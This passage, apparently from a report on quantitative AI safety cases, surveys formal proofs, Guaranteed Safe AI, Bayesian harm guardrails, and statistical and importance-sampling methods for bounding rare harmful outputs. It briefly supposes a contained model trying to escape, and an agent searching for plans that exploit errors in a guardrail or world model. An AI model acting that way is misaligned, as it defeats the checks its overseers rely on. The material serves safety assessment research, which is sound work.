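Other work certifies which model produced a reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that uses a zkSNARK, a type of short cryptographic proof that someone carried out a computation correctly. The provider first commits to a model, then proves that each response came from it. This would expose a routing service that secretly substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker who altered the text in transit. Proofs of this type generally assume that a cheating prover has limited computing power, whereas the soundness error of an interactive proof applies however much computing power the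 prover has.

The proof does not show whether the reply is harmless. It could still close a gap in a safety case, since test results provide little evidence if users reach a different model from the one the developer tested.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Ordinary software is much better suited to formal proof, because each instruction has an exact meaning and engineers can often write down what they want the program to do. The obstacle has been the labor required. Proving the seL4 operating system kernel correct took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

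The project began with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many random or mutated inputs to try to make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests on widely used open-source software. Even a fuzz test that has found nothing for years may have missed a rare input that causes a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how the project turned these tests into theorems. For 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB. This rules out crashes, memory-safety errors (such as writing data past the end of the memory set aside for it) and failed assertions (checks in the code that the programmer expected always to pass).

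The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. A proof can cover them all because it is based on the program's logic instead of individual runs. For example, if a loop copies a file into memory one byte at a time, an engineer can prove that any pass that starts with the program within its allotted space also ends within it. The same argument applies to every pass, so it covers files of any length.

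Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a system in which a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. Nobody will read all of that or needs to, because the kernel rejects a faulty proof whether Claude made an honest mistake or tried to cheat. People still have to read the statement of each theorem and the description of the machine.

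OpenNET reports that along the way Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one that let certain inputs overflow a buffer in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. These bugs are probably the best evidence that the proofs add something to testing.

The results have several limits:

- The theorems concern programs that run on a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a family of processor designs. The same library compiled for an Intel chip consists of different instructions, so the proof does not carry over automatically.
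- A library can pass without being correct. If it returns the wrong answer and exits normally, the theorem still holds.
- Functions that the fuzz test never calls are outside the theorem.
- Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof applies to the repaired version, and people who have not updated get no benefit from it.

Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that it could not prove, so a success rate can't be calculated from the 123 successes alone. The comparison with seL4 also slightly overstates the project's achievement, since the seL4 team proved that the kernel meets its specification, a much stronger result than proving that it does not crash. Even so, the work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes, and such a large reduction in the effort of proof makes many more guarantees practical.

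*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked a model to restate some of the company's software in formal languages and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company does formal verification, call this a good way to find bugs, but the model may restate the software wrongly, just as an automatic translation altered the Navier–Stokes claim. The library project avoids this problem by proving its theorems about the compiled instructions. Its proofs still depend on the specification, which Tolmach and Klaus think is now the main difficulty.

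### Code that an AI writes, and the AI itself

These theorems are all about the libraries and give no assurance about Claude, which might write a flawless proof and also help with a cyberattack. A safety case would be wrong to cite them as evidence of Claude's own safety, though the mistake is easy to make when the same company builds the model and reports the proofs.

A language model is also a program, so an engineer could try to prove things about it. With enough work, the engineer might prove that the software running the model never crashes, whatever the prompt, but the model could still write malware for anyone who asked. Proving that it never does would require a mathematical definition of malware and reasoning about billions of undocumented numbers set by training. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, separates verification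 (whether a system meets its specification) from validation (whether the specification meets people's needs). Validation is fairly easy for a software library that must not crash, but nobody has a specification worth verifying for a general-purpose model.

The software around a model is a more promising target for proof. A program that encloses a model and blocks network connections receives the model's output as input, so a proof that covers every input to the program holds even if the model is far more capable than its developers and is trying to escape. The developers do not have to understand the model. The claim is narrow, but this is the only case where a worst-case guarantee about code is also a guarantee about what an AI system can do.

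### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to extend this kind of guarantee from software to an AI system's effects on the world. The approach has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

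For an AI system that controls an electricity grid, the world model would describe how power flows through the lines, how demand varies and how often equipment fails. The specification might require that the probability of a blackout in any hour stays below one in a million. Before the system switches a line off, the verifier would have to prove that the action keeps the probability below that limit. This guarantee is a failure probability that the developer derives rather than estimates by counting blackouts.

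Dalrymple and colleagues allow each component to vary in strength. The world model might be a trained neural network that nobody can interpret or a set of equations that engineers have checked against physics, and the verifier might run tests or produce a complete proof. The framework thus covers much existing practice, and a reviewer learns little from the label alone. She needs to know how strong each component is, because the guarantee can be no stronger than the weakest one.

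### Bounding the probability of harm

A developer who cannot write down one trustworthy world model could use many instead. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a run-time check that estimates how harmful a proposed action might be and blocks it if the estimate is too high.

The approach starts with a list of theories about how the world works. Each theory gives a probability that a given action will cause harm. One of them is true, but nobody knows which. The system gives every theory a prior, which is its credence in that theory before seeing any data, and updates it by Bayes' rule to get a posterior. Updating raises the credence of theories that predict the data well and lowers the credence of those that do not.

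Averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by their posteriors, can give a badly wrong estimate of the probability of harm. If a theory with a posterior of 1% predicts certain harm and all the others predict none, the average is 1%. But if that theory is true, the real probability is 100%. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for theories that are pessimistic and still plausible.

Their first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. With enough data, the true theory then ends up with the largest posterior, provided that the data can tell the theories apart. The system picks the "cautious" theory, the one with the highest value of

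posterior × predicted probability of harm.

By definition, this product is at least as large for the cautious theory as for the true one. Since the cautious theory's posterior is no larger than the true theory's, its predicted probability of harm must be at least as large, which makes it an upper bound on the real probability of harm. The weakness is that this bound is guaranteed only with enough data, and the developer cannot tell from the result when there is enough.

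The second result drops the assumption of independence, which an AI agent would break because its actions affect what it observes next. Without that assumption, the true theory may never become the most probable one. But with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior never falls below δ times its prior. For the posterior to shrink to a hundredth of the prior, the observations would have to be 100 times as probable under the weighted mixture of all theories as under the true one. When the true theory generates the observations, the chance that this ever happens is at most one in 100.

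Suppose a developer uses this result to build a simple guardrail, assumes that the true theory has a prior of at least one in 1,000, and sets δ to 1%. The guardrail then considers every theory with a posterior of at least one in 100,000 and blocks the action if the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts is above the limit. With probability at least 99%, the true theory is among those considered for as long as the guardrail runs, so the bound holds at every step.

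The guardrail combines three of the numbers that people call the error probability of a safety case. The limit on harm is a failure probability per action, 1 − δ works like a confidence level, and the prior is a credence. The developer can choose δ, but the bound is no more reliable than the prior.

It also depends on demanding assumptions. The list of theories has to include the true one, or one that gives the same predictions, and somebody has to define harm. The system also has to calculate the posteriors correctly, which is infeasible for any realistic list of theories about the world, so it would need approximations. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail will accept may then find cases where the approximation is wrong.

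Excessive caution is also a problem. A prior of one in 1,000 for the true theory is generous. Under a common type of prior that halves with every extra bit needed to write a theory down, a 1,000-bit theory has a prior below one in 10^300. A guardrail that has to consider such improbable theories would also have to consider countless absurd ones, and for almost any action, at least one of those will predict disaster. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge excessive caution and the amount of computation required as open problems. The mathematics is sound, but it currently describes what a guardrail would need, and nobody could put its bound into a safety case for a frontier model.

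### The model of the world and the world

The main objection to Guaranteed Safe AI is that the proof covers only the world model. The proof about the electricity grid could be valid, and the power could still fail because a contractor cut a cable that the model did not include. Similarly, proofs about programs normally assume that memory keeps its contents until the program changes them. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that on many memory chips, repeatedly reading the same rows could flip bits in neighbouring rows. A program with a valid proof could therefore fail because the chip did not behave as the proof assumed.

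A capable AI system makes this worse. If it searches many plans for one that the verifier will approve, it may settle on a plan that passes because of an error in the world model. The errors that matter would then be the ones the search finds, which may be much more harmful than a typical error.

Proponents accept that the guarantee is relative to the model. They reply that every safety argument makes assumptions about the world, and a formal world model at least makes them explicit, so critics can challenge them. The model can also allow for uncertainty by using ranges instead of exact values or, as in the work of Bengio and colleagues, many theories instead of one. Proponents add that the model only needs to cover what matters for the system's task, and that a monitor can compare its predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler, safer system when they diverge.

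The first reply is partly convincing, since a test report also relies on a world model and usually leaves it unstated. The monitor should work well for a grid that slowly diverges from its model. It would help much less if the first sign of an error were the harm itself, as it might be with the release of a pathogen. Restricting the model to what matters for the task works for a grid controller, but a general-purpose assistant talks to millions of people about almost any subject, so there is no obvious part of the world to leave out. The proof does not account for the chance that such assumptions are wrong, so a reviewer has to judge that separately.

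More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including researchers from frontier developers and government safety institutes, reviewed the field after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They hope quantitative methods will one day support the kind of assurance engineers expect for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but they consider these methods neither common nor practical for frontier AI today. They conclude that current techniques cannot give strong assurance about how a frontier system will behave. Among other approaches, they consider it worth developing proofs about AI-written code, about the software that connects a model to its tools, and about containment.

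The library proofs came five months later and make the part about code look considerably more practical than it did in May, but they do not affect the judgement about behaviour. A developer who wants a formal proof in a safety case today should probably start with the containment software, where an engineer can write down the property and a computer can check the proof.

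## Testing: what a run without failures can show

Nobody can yet prove how a frontier model will behave, so a developer has to test it and count the failures. The best possible result is a run with no failures, and what that shows depends first on how long the run is.

Suppose every test is an independent draw from one input distribution, and the model fails each test with probability p. It passes a single test with probability 1 − p, so it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, the tester has to run enough tests that a model with a failure probability of p would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

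(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the tester needs about 3/p tests.

| Claimed upper bound on p | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence | Failures per day at the bound, with a billion messages a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 100,000 |
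| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 1,000 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more tests, but lowering the bound on the failure probability by a factor of 100 takes 100 times as many. Reducing a soundness error takes far fewer runs, because one more run of a verifier with a 1% error lowers it by the same factor.

At a billion messages a day, a failure probability of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day. That may be acceptable for rude replies but surely not for working pathogen recipes. Showing that the system averages less than one failure a day would take about three billion tests without a failure, or three days' worth of messages. More generally, to show that a system will average less than one failure over some period of use, a developer has to test it without a failure on about three times as many inputs as it will receive in that period. Some methods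 need fewer samples but add assumptions.

A model's true failure probability also has to be far below the claimed bound for the model to have a good chance of passing. If it is half the bound, the model will fail at least one test 78% of the time. Even if it is a tenth of the bound, the model will fail at least one test about 26% of the time.

### When the model fails a few tests

The standard way to handle failures is an interval that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. If the model fails k of n tests, the upper end of the interval is the failure probability at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the failure probability at which k or more would have that chance. The interval has a confidence level of at least 95%.

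Three failures in 30,000 tests suggest a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 48,000 to 1 in 3,400. A safety case usually needs only the upper end, so the tester can put the whole 5% error probability on that side. With n tests, the upper bound is then about 3/n with no failures, 4.7/n with one, 6.3/n with two and 17/n with ten. A tester who wants to claim a bound of 1 in 10,000 and allow for one failure therefore needs about 47,400 tests.

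She has to decide this in advance. Suppose she plans 29,956 tests, sees one failure, and only then extends the run to 47,400. A model with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 10,000 can now pass either with no failures in the planned tests or with one failure there and none in the extension, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Readers could not detect this from a report that gives only the final count.

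Most developers will want to fix any failure they find, but a fix changes the system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. They also found diminishing returns from repeated testing and repair. In data from a military-style command and control system, the total test time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testers tend to find the faults that cause failures most often first, so the remaining faults cause failures less often and are harder to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

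### One catastrophe in a billion hours

Civil airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) explains the figure with a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which is about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures and the designers expect none of them in the life of the fleet, each can happen only about once in a billion hours.

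Littlewood and Strigini calculated what an observer should believe after watching a system run for t0 hours without failure. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, so that the system survives another t hours with probability e^(−λt). They also gave the observer a flat prior, which treats all values of λ as equally plausible. After t0 hours without failure, Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior with density t0·e^(−λt0). The probability of surviving another t hours is the average of e^(−λt) over that posterior:

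∫ e^(−λt) · t0·e^(−λt0) dλ = t0 / (t + t0),

where the integral runs over all positive λ. If t equals t0, the result is one half. An observer who has seen 1,000 hours without failure should therefore give even odds on another 1,000 hours, and odds of about one in a million on a billion hours. To give even odds on a billion hours, she would have to watch for a billion hours first.

An observer who starts with a better opinion of the system can reach a stronger conclusion, but a short test contributes little to it. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the system is required to have a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing. The test raises the observer's estimate of that chance from 46% to 50%, so she can conclude that the system meets the requirement only because her estimate was already close to it.

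A good track record does not easily provide such a prior. If a development method has produced n successful systems in a row, an observer who began with no idea how often it works should expect the next system to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, that is 90%. Even this is optimistic, because the formula applies only if the new system is of the same kind as the earlier ones, and a new frontier model may have abilities that none of them had.

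Buhl, Sett and colleagues used, as an illustration, a threshold of one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. To support that threshold by testing alone, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event.

### Why the failure rates of two safeguards cannot simply be multiplied

Combining parts that are each easy to test can give a system a very low failure probability, but only if the parts rarely fail together. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines this approach. Suppose three teams separately write the same program, and a voting device takes the majority answer. Each version fails on an input with probability p, equal to one in a million. If the versions fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is about 3p²,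 or three in a trillion. A system that runs once a second would then fail about once in 90 million hours. But if all three versions fail on the same inputs, voting doesn't help, and the system fails about once in 280 hours.

Different versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of them. Joint failures were so much more common than independence would predict that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

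One reason is that some inputs are hard for every version. Suppose two versions each fail on one input in 1,000, but all these failures fall within the hardest 1% of inputs, where each version fails 10% of the time. Even if their failures on each hard input are independent, both fail on one input in 10,000. Multiplying the two overall failure rates would give one in a million.

A developer who puts a filter behind a language model has the same problem. If the model writes something harmful in one task out of 1,000 and the filter misses one harmful output in 1,000, the combined failure rate can still be higher than one in a million, because the odd phrasing that gets past the model's training may also produce outputs the filter does not recognise. The developer has to measure the filter on the harmful outputs this model produces, and there may be very few of those.

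Testing for independence directly takes as long as testing the whole system. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, joint failures are 1,000 times as common as they would be if failures were independent, yet engineers would probably not see one in 100 years of running the system.

Rushby describes an arrangement in which multiplication is valid. A complex system does the work, and a much simpler monitor watches for danger. The assessor estimates the probability that the monitor has any fault, instead of its failure rate. If the complex system fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a one in 100 chance that the monitor is imperfect, the combined failure probability is at most one in 100,000. This arrangement could suit the containment software discussed above, which may be small enough to prove correct. It would not suit a filter that has to recognise malware, because nobody could seriously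 give such a filter a 99% chance of being perfect. The probability that the monitor is imperfect is also a judgement about its design, so it needs its own support.

### No universal limit

Many readers concluded from the 1993 paper that nobody could ever support a failure probability for software below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had never proposed such a limit. An assessor can support a pair of numbers, a claimed failure probability and the confidence in it, and which pairs are feasible depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. An assessor may be able to support a far stronger pair for a shutdown system with a few lines of code than for an air traffic control network.

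Computers had also made testing much cheaper by 2011, and language models are cheap to test compared with aircraft. If a test costs one cent, three million tests cost $30,000. Three billion would cost $30 million, which a large company could afford for an important claim.

But as the number of tests grows, other doubts become more important. Littlewood and Strigini mention the equipment that runs the tests and the "oracle" that decides whether each answer is right, which for a language model is the judge. If the judge misses half of all harmful outputs at random, 30,000 clean results support a bound of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, which is tolerable. But no number of clean results supports any bound on a type of harm that the judge always misses, such as attack code in an obscure programming language.

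An alternative is to rely less on the software. The 1993 paper cites British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, so they had to add separate protection. An AI developer could similarly restrict who can use a model, or require a person to approve dangerous actions, and make a more modest claim about the model itself.

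### Whether a design fault can have a probability

The 2011 article also describes a dispute among safety engineers. Some think it makes no sense to give design faults a probability, because a program with a bug fails every time it receives the input that triggers the bug, whereas a bearing wears out at an unpredictable time. They conclude that demanding a probability wastes money and encourages self-deception. Industry standards also disagree. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, lists how many failure-free demands support each level of claim, with numbers that match the 3/p rule. The aviation standard DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software failure rates from measures of the development process, because its writers did not trust the results.

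In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) defend the sceptical view with examples. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run for about 35,000 hours without failure and then failed on 29 February 2020. Another program fails on its 65,536th run, after 65,535 successes, because a counter overflows. They prefer to rely on formal methods and sound development practice. They note that no airliner had crashed in passenger service because software developed to the aviation standard failed to meet its requirements. In the accidents where software played a part, the requirements themselves were wrong.

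The usual answer is that although the bug is certainly there, the arrival of an input that triggers it is uncertain. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, part of a mailing-list exchange with Tudor, Littlewood (2015) suggested speaking of the reliability of the software and its environment as a pair. The 2022 paper drew two more replies, Littlewood and Strigini's *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* and Ladkin's (2022) *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*. Ladkin argues that the 2022 paper's examples do not meet the conditions of the statistical model they are supposed to discredit.

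This seems right about the leap-year bug. Four years of consecutive days are not a random sample of dates, and 10,000 tests on dates drawn at random from the full four-year cycle would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing 29 February. But a tester would draw dates at random only if she suspected that the date mattered, and the sceptics are right that software can depend on features of its surroundings that nobody thought to vary.

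The objection in principle is weaker for language models because their outputs vary randomly, so a failure has a probability even when the input is fixed. But the practical objection about hidden conditions applies to them at least as much as to other software.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood and Strigini's flat prior poorly describes what most assessors believe. An assessor usually knows something about a system before the test, but few could justify a prior that gives a probability to every possible failure rate. When the test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior's exact shape. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, and a theorem then identifies which prior consistent with those beliefs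 gives the least confidence in the claim.

Suppose the claim is that a model fails in less than 1 in 10,000 tasks. Before the test, the assessor is 90% confident that the model meets a stricter goal of 1 in a million, perhaps because of evidence about its safeguards. She has no view on how to spread the 90% below the goal or the other 10% above it. The most pessimistic prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in a million, where a model that meets the goal is least likely to pass the test. It puts the 10% just above 1 in 10,000, where a model that violates the claim is most likely to pass. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in the claim after n tests without failure is at least

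0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)^n / [0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)^n + 0.1 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)^n].

Confidence that the model meets the goal reaches 95% after about 7,550 tests without a failure, a quarter of the number in the table above. The good model would have a 99% chance of passing them all, and the bad one a 47% chance, so this result roughly doubles the odds that the model meets the goal, from 9:1 to 19:1. An assessor who started with only 10% confidence would need about 51,900 tests to reach 95%.

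Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. The ordinary calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to claim with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. The required distance falls to 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, and rises to 476 million with 10% prior confidence.

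The method requires fewer tests only because of the prior. In the example with 7,550 tests, nearly half of all models with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass, so the test is a weak check on an overly optimistic prior. Anyone using this method in a safety case needs to justify the 90% as carefully as they report the tests. The method also cannot support a bound tighter than the goal, however long the run, because the assessor has expressed no belief about how far below the goal the failure rate might be.

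If the assessor thinks that no model could have a failure rate below one in a billion, a single failure raises the number of tests she needs from 7,550 to about 123,000. The increase is so large because her confidence rested on the model being extremely safe, and such a model would hardly ever fail.

Zhao and colleagues also consider what happens when a company updates the software. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is sure that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. If she is only 99% sure, the new version has to drive about another 19 million miles. If she is 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed. The requirement is higher because she had a strong independent reason to trust the old version, while all she has for the new one is an 80% belief that it is no worse.

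### How passing more tests can lower confidence

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops this assumption. In its model, x is the overall probability of failure and λ is the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. The tests are independent if λ equals x. If λ is higher than x, failures cluster. If λ = 1, the system either passes every test or fails every test, so a system with x = 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% probability of passing any number of tests.

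Suppose the assessor from the last example thinks there is a 5% chance that the test results are positively correlated like this. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives the most pessimistic prior for such an assessor. It assigns the 5% to the case where the model narrowly violates the claim and its test results are all the same. The table shows the minimum confidence she can have in the claim.

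| Tests without failure | Confidence if she is certain that the tests are independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 7,550 | 95% | 92.4% |
| 50,000 | 99.9% | 94.4% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 3 million | over 99.9% | 47% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

When she includes the doubt, her confidence peaks just below 95% and then falls. A model that fails once in a million tasks would almost certainly have failed in ten million tests. A perfect record over that many tests is much easier to explain if something kept failures from appearing, such as tests that were too easy or a faulty judge.

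Confidence falls almost to zero partly because the method pessimistically assumes that the model is no better than the goal. An assessor who also believed that the failure rate might be far lower would lose less confidence. Salako and Zhao show that if the assessor is 90% confident that the system has no faults at all, a long run without failures does not reduce her confidence. In this example it would level off at 94.7%. Such confidence that a system has no faults may be reasonable for a simple reactor shutdown system, but nobody would have it about a language model.

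The peak below 95% is the more useful result for a developer because it shows that, once the run is long enough, more tests of the same kind add almost no confidence. The developer then has to address the doubt about the testing itself. One way is to mix known harmful outputs into those the judge reviews and check that it catches them. A few real failures can also help, because they show that the tests can produce a failure and that the judge can recognise one. In Salako and Zhao's calculations, confidence can then approach certainty if enough successes follow, although this takes many more tests.

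### A changing model, related prompts and unfamiliar users

The formula (1 − p)^n assumes a fixed system, but developers often retrain a model, rewrite its instructions, connect new tools or adjust its filters. Daniels and Tudor point out that a reliability claim holds only for the version engineers tested, on the same hardware. A small change to ordinary software may affect one component that an engineer can identify, but retraining can alter a model's behaviour on almost any input, so it is hard to justify being even 99% sure that the new version is no worse. An assistant that remembers past conversations also changes as people use it, without any update from the developer.

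Independence is hard to achieve because people seldom write 30,000 unrelated prompts. They are more likely to write 300 and have a program produce 100 variations of each. If the model treats all variations of a prompt alike, the developer has only 300 independent tests, and a run without failures supports a bound of about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. In practice, the effective number of tests will be somewhere between 300 and 30,000, and the developer can estimate it by checking how often variations of the same prompt give different results. Long tasks have a similar problem because an agent that misreads its instructions at the start may repeat the mistake in every later step. Counting the whole task as one test is safer than counting each message separately.

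The test inputs also have to be representative of later use. For a model already on the market, a developer can sample last month's conversations, but people may use a new model for tasks that nobody tried with the old one. The developer can check how closely the test inputs match actual use only after release. Attacks are harder to represent, because someone who finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards can send it thousands of times and share it with others. The failure probability per message then depends on how many people attack the system and how often they try, and the developer cannot learn either from a random sample of ordinary use.

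## Experiments: measuring rare harmful outputs

Whether a model fails depends on which prompt it happens to receive and which reply it happens to sample. A model that refuses a request 9,999 times may comply the next time. If μ(x) is the probability that prompt x gets a harmful reply, the failure probability is the average of μ(x) over the input distribution. An average of one in a million could mean that every prompt carries a one-in-a-million risk, or that one prompt in a million gets a harmful reply every time. An attacker would need about a million attempts in the first case, whatever prompts they used, but only one in the second if they knew the right prompt.

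Simple counts of failures don't separate the two draws. Since 2024, several groups have studied each draw on its own and looked for methods that need fewer samples than the 3/p rule requires.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, hold the prompt fixed and measure how likely a harmful reply is. They took 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, and added nothing to get around the models' training. They sampled 10,000 replies to each request from each of five open models, or 3.13 million replies per model, and had a judge model score them. For comparison, they took the single reply each model gives to a request when it always picks the most probable next word.

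| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rises from about 5 requests to about 232. In a test with one reply per request, it would also have scored level with Qwen2.5-7B, although the two models are ten points apart after 10,000 replies.

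These percentages are shares of requests, not replies. If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful reply, 10,000 tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one. The last column is therefore roughly the share of requests whose risk is above one in 10,000, and the failure rate per reply can still be low.

### Importance sampling

Three million replies per model is a lot for a routine test, but still too few to measure a risk far below one in 10,000 for any single request. Importance sampling is a standard statistical method for estimating such small risks with fewer replies. The tester samples from an altered model that often gives harmful replies, then corrects for the alteration.

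For a fixed prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives reply y, and q(y) the probability that the altered model gives it. Let h(y) be 1 if y is harmful and 0 otherwise. Then the risk is

μ = Σ p(y) h(y) = Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)] · h(y).

The second sum is an average over replies from the altered model, in which each harmful reply counts with the weight w(y) = p(y)/q(y). The tester can therefore draw N replies from the altered model and calculate

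μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ).

She can compute the weights by multiplying the probabilities each model assigns to the successive words of the reply. Over many runs, μ̂ averages to μ, as long as the altered model can produce every harmful reply the original can.

Suppose a model asked for a phishing email has only two harmful replies. It complies outright with a probability of 2 in 100,000, and it refuses but then adds a usable example with a probability of 8 in 100,000. The true risk is one in 10,000, and a tester who draws 1,000 ordinary replies has a 90% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Suppose the altered model complies outright 10% of the time and adds the example 40% of the time. Both replies then have a weight of 0.0002. About 500 of 1,000 replies will be harmful, and the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 3%. Ordinary sampling would take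 about ten million replies to match that precision.

Real altered models match the original much less closely. Angell and colleagues used a version of each model that refuses less often, and kept it fairly close to the original so that the weights would not vary too much. They matched the accuracy of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate risks of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in answers to innocent questions.

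They checked their estimates only down to a failure rate of about one in 10,000. The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary replies, which would contain one failure on average at that rate, and the comparison left out requests whose ordinary replies contained no failures. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and no independent evidence confirms those.

### Failures that the altered model rarely produces

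Suppose instead that the altered model complies outright half the time but adds the example after a refusal only once in 10,000 replies. The weights are now 0.00004 and 0.8. About nine in ten runs of 1,000 replies will not include the second failure, and their estimate will be 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true risk. In most other runs, the second failure will appear once and raise the estimate to 82 in 100,000, eight times too high. The average over all runs is still correct, but no single run comes close. When the second failure is missing, the tester gets no warning that the estimate is too low, because all the harmful replies she sees have the same weight and the usual formula gives a standard error of only 3% of the estimate.

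Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, express the problem as a formula for the variance of the estimate:

Var(μ̂) / μ² = (1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the share of the altered model's replies that are harmful, and χ² measures how unevenly the alteration raises the probabilities of different harmful replies. In the first phishing example, r is one half and χ² is zero. In the second, r is still about one half, but χ² is about 3,200, and the variance is nearly two thirds of what ordinary sampling would give. It is fairly easy to make an altered model more harmful, but hard to raise the probability of every kind of failure by a similar factor, including kinds nobody has seen.

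Yang and colleagues train the altered model to fail more often while penalising it for drifting from the original, and they use the observed weights to adjust the penalty. They acknowledge that these weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths", but their results are by far the best yet for very rare events. They tested more than 300 events, with reference probabilities as low as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small, an early model, and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. When the event was a particular token appearing, with a probability between one in a billion and one in ten million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. With 128 replies per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events this rare typically fell within a factor of 16 of the reference value.

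An estimate like this is not an upper bound, and a cautious tester can't easily turn it into one. Suppose she draws half of her 1,000 replies from the original model, in case the altered one misses some kind of failure. Such a failure can appear only in the 500 ordinary replies, so by the 3/p rule she can rule out only a risk above about 0.6%. The method needs fewer replies because it assumes that the altered model produces every important kind of failure, and a safety case would have to argue for that assumption separately.

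### Lower bounds that hold with certainty

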